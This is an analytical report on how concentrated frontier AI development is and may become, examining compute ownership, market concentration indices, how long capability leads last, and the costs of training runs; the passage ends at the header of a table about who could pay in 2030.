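# Concentrated and less concentrated futures for frontier AI development

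## What it means for a few actors to control AI development

Frontier AI development is the building of general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few organisations do it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists five at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. That number could stay about the same, fall to one or grow to dozens. The number matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. If only a few organisations can produce AGI, they decide when it appears and, at least at first, on what terms anyone else may use it.

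People who expect a few actors to control AI development usually argue that training is so expensive that few can pay for it, and that those who do pay earn the revenue that funds the next round. The usual counterargument is that methods spread quickly and the cost of any given capability keeps falling.

### Training, inference and compute

A general-purpose model is a neural network whose weights, a very large set of numbers set during training, determine how it turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good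 outputs and penalises bad ones as the model attempts tasks. It works especially well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

Running the finished model is called inference. It used to need relatively little computing power, but "reasoning" models need more because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the progress since January 2025 to post-training and extra computing during inference, and less to larger models. Training the next model, running experiments for it, and serving paying customers therefore compete for a developer's chips.

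Compute is the computing power used in AI development. People measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), chips or money. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

### Why nobody knows how large AGI-scale training will be

AGI-scale training means all the experiments and training runs needed to develop the first AGI, not only the final run. Estimates of its size differ by many orders of magnitude.

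Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with test batteries that psychologists built for people. The systems of 2025 fell short of that bar, with long-term memory among their worst gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that this standard leaves out autonomous agency and does not settle whether good performance on prompted tasks is enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a more direct test of the ability to work, a November 2026 trial in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. A system might pass the psychologists' tests well before it could hold a job, and passing the tests could take much less compute.

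Even with the target fixed, estimates of the compute required rest on thin evidence. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that training a system able to automate every task would take about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and calls the parameter highly uncertain. Effective FLOP count better algorithms as extra compute, so if a new method halves the operations needed for a result, each operation counts double. *GATE* puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10²⁵, which makes its central estimate some 60 billion times larger. Better algorithms could close part of that gap, but *GATE* by default caps their gains at a factor of 100,000, which would still leave a run needing more than 600,000 times the physical compute of the one in 2025.

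The central estimate goes back to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the human brain and from evolution. Her work also includes a far smaller figure, the very roughly 10²⁴ operations a person performs in the first thirty years of life. By 2025 the largest training runs had used fifty times that many operations without producing AGI, so the figure is a poor guide to what present methods need. It does give some reason to think that much more efficient methods are possible, since human brains develop general intelligence with that much computation. Any scenario about who can afford AGI has to assume how much computation it requires, and that assumption can determine the outcome before any economic factors are considered.

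### One actor, a few actors, many

A concentrated world is a future in which one to about five actors can carry out AGI-scale training. In a less concentrated world, many independent actors can do so, or can match the leaders' results soon afterwards through their own development. A company with enough chips, staff and money counts as capable even if it currently uses them for something else. There is plenty of such capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

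Writers draw the line between concentrated and decentralised development in different places. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI, so a world with three rival companies counts as decentralised. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from one superintelligent system under a global authority to a network of many AI agents, people and institutions, with a handful of nationalised projects in between. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects the industry to have "three, maybe four" players, like cloud computing, rather than a monopoly. That world would be concentrated by the definition above but decentralised by the Centre's.

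One actor and a few actors should be treated separately because a few actors still compete with each other. A rival can undercut a price or publish what another developer withholds. It is less clear how far rivals would restrain each other in more serious matters. Amodei told Patel that he was sceptical that three or four companies would check one another if their models all derived from the same thing. The upper limit of "about five" is only a convention. With many actors, no small group could withhold the technology by agreement, and no single government could easily reach all of them.

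### Development, access, profit and political power

Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates AI development from the provision of AI services (who hosts the models) and from control over them (who decides what tasks they do), so AI can be concentrated in one sense but not another. At the time, he judged development to be concentrating, found moderately strong evidence that hosting was consolidating too, and thought control was fairly diffuse because millions of users direct the systems for their own purposes.

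Hosting and control together determine access, meaning who may use the capability and how freely. Profit is a separate matter. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Following Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Power can be economic, political or military, or it can concern what people know and believe. A government that uses AI to repress its citizens may gain political power from models that somebody else trained. Concentrated development can therefore make it easier to concentrate political power, but it does not guarantee that outcome, and political power can also become concentrated without it.

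In the comments on *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated*, a reader raised a serious objection to treating these kinds of concentration separately. The reader argued that one leads to the next, because whoever has the models and the hardware can cut everyone else off, and probably would during a rapid advance. Barnett answered with the example of rented servers. Amazon owns the machines and has the final say in a conflict, but it depends on its customers' money, so in practice the customers choose what the machines run. He conceded that a government could nationalise AI by law, and that observers would then have been wrong all along about who was in control.

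Developers have a reason to share access to their AI as long as they need customers. If a developer could earn or achieve more by keeping its AGI for its own use, it would lose that reason. Concentrated development is therefore less likely to restrict access to today's systems than to systems close to AGI.

Some simple cases show how the kinds of concentration come apart.

Suppose one developer trains AGI and publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and profit probably spreads as well, because competing hosts can all offer it. The developer also gives up some power, since nobody can recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards, but it still decides whether to publish the next model. This world is still concentrated, because one actor controls development and having a copy of a model does not enable others to produce its successor. That could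 change if the published AGI were itself good at AI research and its new owners had enough compute to use it for that.

Suppose that two developers rent all their chips from three companies. This is not far from present arrangements, in which some developers pre-train on compute that others supply. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. In the example, there are two actors if we count the chips' users and three if we count their owners. If the owners also have the skill to train models, five actors can do it. The world is concentrated on any of these counts, but who holds the control depends on the contracts and on whether a developer that loses one supplier can find another. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that established technology companies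 have both the means and the motive to use computing infrastructure against competitors. Dependence on others also limits what a leading developer can do. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* argues, against the scenario AI 2027, that a leading laboratory needs outside capital, suppliers and customers, and that these will push it to use compute for products when it might have used that compute to improve its own AI.

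The last case is a world of many developers that all buy from one chip maker, which also resembles the present. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the production of the most advanced chips at around 90%. This world is less concentrated by number of developers, but much of the profit may still go to the chip maker. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* treats such critical points in the supply chain as a problem for national security as well as for prices. The developers are independent in the sense that matters as long as the chip maker sells to anyone who pays. If it rations chips, by its own choice or on a government's orders, then the chip maker or the government picks who can train AGI, and the many developers may become a few within one generation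 of chips.

### The economic argument in four premises

The argument that money will produce a concentrated world has four premises:

1. AGI-scale training costs more than all but a few can pay.
2. Commercial revenue sustains those few but not many others.
3. Investors, lenders or states cover what revenue does not.
4. Algorithmic progress does not bring the same capability within others' reach before the lead matters.

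The first premise is about AGI, so the price of today's models does not establish it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that only a few companies could afford what training cost at the time. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which many large companies and most governments could afford if they wanted to. The premise looks stronger if one counts the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, not just training, was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's list of work.

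The second premise rests on economies of scale. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while serving each additional customer costs little, so the average cost falls as output grows. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) infers a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In the interview with Patel, Amodei makes a similar argument about entry. A newcomer must spend perhaps $100 billion and match skills that the incumbents took years to build, and its entry then lowers the profit margins that attracted it.

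The third premise is included because even the leading developers' revenue doesn't cover the infrastructure they plan to build. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers' plans cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, makes a distinction that helps in assessing the fourth premise. As chips and algorithms improve, more actors can train a model of a given performance (the access effect), while every actor, including the leaders, gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). The access effect can be quick. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. AGI is a fixed capability, so if progress continues, the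 access effect should eventually bring it within many actors' reach. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how soon the lead matters. A one-year lead might be worthless if AGI spreads through the economy slowly, but decisive if the leader can use AGI to build something better within months.

The first premise explains why rivals are excluded at the start, and the fourth explains why they can't catch up in time. If either is false, many actors can train AGI or catch up soon after, unless the market excludes them. Under the second premise, revenue sustains the few but not many others. The lack of revenue for others is a further reason for exclusion, and an important one if, say, twenty companies could pay for AGI-scale training once but could never earn the money back. Whether revenue sustains the few only helps determine whether they are AI companies that live on their sales or firms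 and states with money from elsewhere.

The third premise explains how a few developers can keep spending more than they earn. It favours developers that lenders and governments trust, but it doesn't rule anyone out. Generous financing might even reduce concentration if investors back a dozen developers at once. If financing becomes scarce, AGI-scale training may be delayed, or only the richest companies may continue it, so the result need not be a less concentrated world.

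Amodei himself gave Patel an argument against both the first and fourth premises. If AI models can build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy and leave no developer with a protected position. He thought this would happen well after very capable AI arrives. Patel thought the industry might already be prone to diffusion, since algorithmic progress in AI spreads faster than most technologies.

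The third premise includes governments as a source of money, and the sums could be large. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that the shares of American output that went to the Manhattan Project and to NASA at their peaks would come to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. But a government can also use its legal powers to concentrate development, for instance by nationalising the leading developers or forbidding everyone else to train models. This doesn't depend on any of the four premises, so it would work even if AGI-scale training turned out to be cheap.

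## How concentrated frontier AI is now

How concentrated frontier AI looks depends on the measure. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, and their share has grown since 2024. However, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Two developers lead the rest in capability. A new model usually overtakes the best one within a couple of months, though it often comes from the same company.

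### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI calculates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own the biggest fleets of data centres) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI gave the share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the exact level is uncertain. Both versions are hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, because adding Meta's share of roughly 10% would put the five-firm total above either of Epoch AI's figures.

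Nobody keeps a public register of chips, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This method leaves out chips smuggled into China, groups a significant minority of owners as "Other", and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them.

That last choice matters a lot because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, but it rents much of it to outsiders or uses it to rank advertisements, so its laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses less than Google owns. In September 2026 Epoch AI therefore published separate estimates of how much compute five developers use for research, training and inference combined. The medians for the end of 2025 range from 1.74 million H100-equivalents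 at OpenAI to 615,000 at SpaceXAI, and they add up to about 6.1 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the quality of these estimates varies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts that power into a number of chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate.

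The figure for Anthropic comes mainly from OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, according to taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch widened the margin of error. But the other evidence doesn't clearly support a larger number. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity in the memo was about three-quarters of OpenAI's.

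Epoch estimates Google DeepMind's compute by assuming that 69% of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned were running and that DeepMind had 46% of those. The 46% is based on a remark by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and on guesses about DeepMind's share of each half. The result could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess about how the company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

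Converting these numbers into shares of world compute requires an estimate of how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and the share rises to 51%. The five developers therefore probably used under half of the world's running AI compute. The remaining chips likely run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

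### One index, several markets

Unlike a combined market share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index distinguishes one giant and four small firms from five equal ones. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which the American competition authorities use to judge mergers, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

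The table shows the index calculated in two ways from Epoch's September medians. The first treats the five developers as the whole market, and the second measures their shares against all the world's AI compute, taken as 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the five (%) | Squared | Share of world compute (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 | 10.9 | 119 |
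| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 | 9.9 | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 | 6.2 | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Total (before rounding) | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 | 38.3 | 325 |

For the five companies alone, the index is about 2,200, well above the American threshold. It would be about 2,450 if DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range. But our decision to limit the market to five companies guaranteed a result above the threshold, because the lowest possible score for five firms is 2,000, which occurs when their shares are equal.

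Measured by their shares of world compute use, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points to the index. We don't know how the other users divide the rest. Even if each were as large as SpaceXAI, the index for the whole market would be about 560.

The difference would matter in a merger case. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if OpenAI bought Anthropic, the index among the five would rise by about 1,100 points. The American authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points and either the market is highly concentrated (an index above 1,800) or the merged firm would hold over 30% of it. This merger would meet both tests. Measured against world compute, it would add about 160 points, but neither presumption would apply because the index would be far below 1,800 and the merged company would hold 18% of the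 market.

Measured concentration changes with the definition of the market. If the market is defined by ownership of chips, the five hyperscalers contribute between 1,150 and 1,500 points, given that Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute and Meta a tenth. If it is defined by use of chat assistants, ChatGPT alone is enough to cross the threshold. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46.4% of monthly users at the end of May 2026, which contributes 2,153 points (46.4 squared).

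None of these markets quite fits the question of who could train AGI. The American guideline covers products that firms sell, and compute is an input, so the 1,800 threshold is only a rough guide. Counting all compute usefully includes chips that are now used to rank advertisements but could train models instead. It also makes the field look more open than it probably is, because many of those chips belong to the same few hyperscalers, and many of their users lack the staff or a large enough block of chips to train a frontier model. Ownership is a better guide to who could redirect chips quickly, at least where contracts allow it.

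### If two developers keep outgrowing the rest

The low share of world compute may not last. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch supposes that two developers hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach 84% after five years, which Epoch rounds to about 80%. Two equal developers with 80% between them would contribute 3,200 points to the index, enough for the market to count as highly concentrated even under its widest definition.

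At about five and a half years, the two developers would need more chips than exist. Growth in the rest of the world's compute would slow before then, from 2.75-fold in the first year of the illustration to only 28% in the fifth.

Once the leaders use nearly all available compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling it every year, they would need the chip and data-centre industries to quadruple the world's stock every year. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually, which would provide only a small part of that growth, so Epoch calculates that capital spending would have to more than double each year. Such spending was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and it absorbed most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would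 bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise the leaders' compute will grow more slowly, but it will still grow, because even constant spending adds new and better chips every year.

The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates, and Epoch warns that a couple of years of data can't establish a trend. There is some evidence that the leaders are still pulling ahead. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and some outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. But OpenAI forecast only a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before. If growth in both companies' computing power slowed in the same proportion,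 to about 3.3-fold a year, they would hold about a third of world compute after five years instead of four-fifths.

A large share of compute also does not necessarily shut out everyone else. In Epoch's illustration, the developers and companies outside the leading pair would have nearly 50 times as much compute after the five years. If AGI needs some fixed amount of compute, one of them might have enough despite its small share.

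### How many developers are close to the lead

When market shares are hard to measure, the American guideline allows the authorities to count significant competitors. For frontier AI, one can count the developers within a given lag of the leader using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. For example, a developer is within six months of the lead if its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months ago.

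In June 2026 the top score was 161.3, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had matched the best score from three months earlier (157.9). Google DeepMind had also passed the best score from six months earlier (154.7), and Meta had missed it by less than 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. At least seven developers had matched the best score from nine months earlier (150.0), including Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. DeepSeek and xAI (now SpaceXAI) were just short of it. So there were two, three or at least seven frontier developers, depending on how long a lead has to be before it matters.

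This ranking differs from the ranking by compute. SpaceXAI is among the five developers in Epoch's compute data, yet it scored below all three Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far, but it states that those five had the most compute capacity in 2025 and 2026. A follower outside those five can evidently come within nine months of the lead. However, a good score doesn't show that the follower could have got there first, without the leaders' published methods or models to learn from. The count also includes only models that outsiders can test, so it would understate the lead of a developer with a much better unreleased system.

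### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of the 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

Counting changes in the leading model can understate concentration, because a company can overtake itself. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having "changed hands 17 times" and reads the chart partly as a sign of much fiercer competition, but those 17 changes are between models. Some were within OpenAI, as when o1-mini lost the lead to o1 and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro. Epoch's scores imply seven successive leading models from August 2025 to June 2026, six from OpenAI and one, Gemini 3 Pro, from Google DeepMind. The best model therefore changed six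 times in those ten months, while the leading company changed only twice.

Some changes in the lead are also too small to trust. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even when the difference is well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new benchmarks and models are added. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch's later scores, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

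Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023, and in smaller steps, which shortens each model's time in the lead whether or not there are more competitors. Even so, no company has recently led alone for anything like the year that OpenAI did with GPT-4. This turnover is decent evidence against a world with one actor, but much weaker evidence against a world with a few, because two or three companies could trade the lead indefinitely.

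### New developers and failed ones

Money has not been enough to put a company in front. Second Thoughts' commentary *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) counts five companies able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and judges that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, had little success to show for it. xAI had so little use for Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centres, that it rented all of it to Anthropic. The commentary cites an informal survey on AI coding tools in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini, though this is weak evidence about Google's position in other uses. If the commentary's judgement is right, fewer companies can compete than can pay, and concentration at the frontier has causes besides cost, including management and the ability to keep good researchers.

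Failure of this kind may be temporary. In May, Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to expect that Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general-purpose model. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ranked Meta third among AI laboratories, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only one ranking, but it suggests that a company with enough chips and cash can recover from a bad year, which a start-up usually can't.

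The OECD finds that the number of developers and providers of generative models has grown and prices have fallen, despite high entry costs and the presence of a few technology giants. Most of the newcomers do not train models at or near the highest capability, so they compete for customers, but few are candidates for AGI-scale training.

*Generative AI* (2026), prepared by the consultancy RBB Economics for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also emphasizes falling prices and the overtaking of leading models. It finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and favors vigilance over broad, pre-emptive regulation. CCIA is a trade association of technology and communications firms, some of which would benefit if regulators agreed. Still, Epoch's data support the claim that leading models keep losing their place. The report also notes that start-ups capture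 most new revenue from applications. Many of those start-ups build on models that others have trained, so their success is little evidence of who can train the next model.

Küsters and Kullas (2026) are more worried in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, written for the think tank cep. They acknowledge that the use of efficient open-source models has increased dramatically but still regard compute as the most significant bottleneck. The two assessments differ more on regulation than on the facts. Competition between two or three developers can be enough to bring prices down, even if a fourth can't get the chips to join them.

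## What frontier training costs and who can pay

Published figures for the cost of training a model can differ twentyfold without contradicting one another, because "training cost" can mean four different things. The cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, is the smallest. The cost of research compute also includes experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. The development budget adds staff and data. The fourth is the cost of buying the data centre, which often falls to someone other than the developer. Whether only a few developers can afford to build AGI depends a good deal on which of these costs a developer has to pay.

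### Four costs at one developer

The best published breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and training, and $1.8 billion on serving users, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of the $5 billion to the final runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that share. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2.10 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $390 million. The low and high ends of the ranges give $130 million and $1.2 billion.

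*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited accounts that OpenAI's research and development expense for 2024 was $7.8 billion. That is $2.8 billion more than Epoch AI's figure. The difference would cover staff, data and other costs, but it is only a rough estimate because the two numbers come from different documents.

None of this includes the purchase of data centres, since OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft. For the earlier GPT-4, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of both buying and using the hardware.

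| | GPT-4, released in 2023 | All of OpenAI's models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $40 million | about $500 million |
| Research compute | $90 million | about $5 billion |
| Development budget | roughly $140–190 million | $7.8 billion |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | borne by cloud companies |

The development budget for GPT-4 is calculated from the other figures, using Cottier and colleagues' finding that hardware made up 47–64% of the total for the models they studied. The $800 million covers servers and networking but not the building that houses them, and it is still twenty times the cost of the final run.

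Renting spares a developer that outlay, but less than it used to, because long contracts that can't be cancelled can leave a renter with much of an owner's risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud contracts lasting seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That averages $45–64 billion a year.

### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

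Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. Their main method charges a training run for the value that its chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value because newer ones do more per dollar, and at the historical rate a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. In simplified form:

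cost of chips ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A chip used on a run for 100 days therefore adds about 9% of its starting value to the cost, which explains why buying the hardware costs so much more than using it for one run. Electricity made up only 2–6% of the development cost of the four models examined in detail, and staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49%.

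By this method, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Growth rises to about 3-fold a year if models trained on Google's own chips are excluded. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the prices of those chips because Google didn't sell them. Extrapolating the trend from GPT-4's cost of $40 million, they forecast a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027, which only a handful of large companies and governments could afford.

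Later evidence on that forecast is mixed. When GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, the trend implied a cost of about $220 million. Halving the $390 million rental price above to estimate the cost of ownership gives nearly the same figure, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the match could be luck. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and expects the next generation to reverse this. Little data exists on closed models' training runs after early 2025, so it is hard to tell whether any has cost more than a billion dollars.

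The other costs kept rising. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) also relays this figure from the Financial Times. Zitron found that $10.6 billion of it went to Microsoft, probably for training. Another $6 billion went to Microsoft as a cost of revenue, and together the two sums roughly match OpenAI's reported cloud bill of about $16 billion. The whole cloud bill, including the cost of serving customers, grew about 2.4-fold in 2025 and should triple in 2026 to $50 billion, the figure OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave in testimony.

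Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A chart in R&D World puts its research and development spending for those six months at $9.74 billion, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent. OpenAI raised the compute target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

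Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. At OpenAI in 2024, the ratio was about ten. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's research also contributes to models it hasn't released yet, but it suggests that a forecast of the cost of final runs covered a shrinking share of the cost of competing at the frontier.

Epoch AI (2026) now estimates a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other estimates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

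### The five-million-dollar counterexample

DeepSeek-V3, described by the Chinese company DeepSeek in late 2024, seems to break the pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that its final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. About 1,900 chips could finish DeepSeek's run in two months, at a total cost of $5.6 million if each chip costs $2 an hour.

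Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that DeepSeek's V3, trained for about $5 million, shows that high training costs do not keep competitors out. V3 far outperformed GPT-4, which they say cost over $100 million, and came only slightly behind OpenAI's best model of the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million excludes the research DeepSeek needed before it could train so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib accept this but don't think it changes much. They reply that OpenAI's published training costs also exclude research, and that now that DeepSeek has done its research, anyone can repeat the result for about $5 million.

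They are right about the comparison. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million, or about $80 million at rental prices. V3's run cost between a seventh and a fourteenth as much, which is a large saving in 21 months, even leaving out research costs for both models.

The claim about repetition is weaker. It holds for V3 itself, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the leaders needs a new recipe every few months, and somebody has to work each one out. The accounts of two other Chinese followers better indicate the cost. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute over a year ending in mid-2025, with 12.3% going to final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million over a slightly later year, with 22.6% going to final runs. If followers could skip most experiments, final runs should take a much larger share of their compute than of OpenAI's. Only MiniMax fits that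 prediction, and its share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

In dollars, though, followers spend much less than leaders. In 2024, Z.ai spent about 4% as much as OpenAI on research compute, and by June 2026 it had matched the best capability score from nine months earlier. Its spending had probably grown by then, but following nine months behind still seems to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, far more than $5 million and far less than the leaders' billions.

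Reaching a capability first may cost more than copying it. Josephson and his colleagues reviewed past improvements in algorithms and found that the largest ones, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, showed their full benefit only with a lot of compute. The most effective methods in DeepSeek-V3 were of this kind. The Josephson team's own experiments used a very small model, so the finding rests mostly on the historical review. Tom Davidson, a researcher whom Josephson cites, objects that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now occupy hundreds of H100s. If he is right, a cheap final run can depend on expensive discoveries, and the developer of the first AGI will have no earlier recipe to copy. How far copying closes the gap depends on how the cost of a fixed capability falls over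 time.

### Who could pay in 2030

Suppose the most expensive final run of 2025 cost $1 billion, which is probably too high but easy to scale. Under two published growth rates, the equivalent run in 2030 would cost about $80 billion (2.4-fold a year) or $525 billion (3.5-fold a year). Cottier and colleagues' confidence interval alone would allow anything from $32 billion to $205 billion.

The table compares these costs with the money companies and governments have available today. The counts are rough and are calculated as if the whole cost fell in one year.

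| Cost | Example | Companies that could pay from a year's operating cash flow | Governments that could pay |
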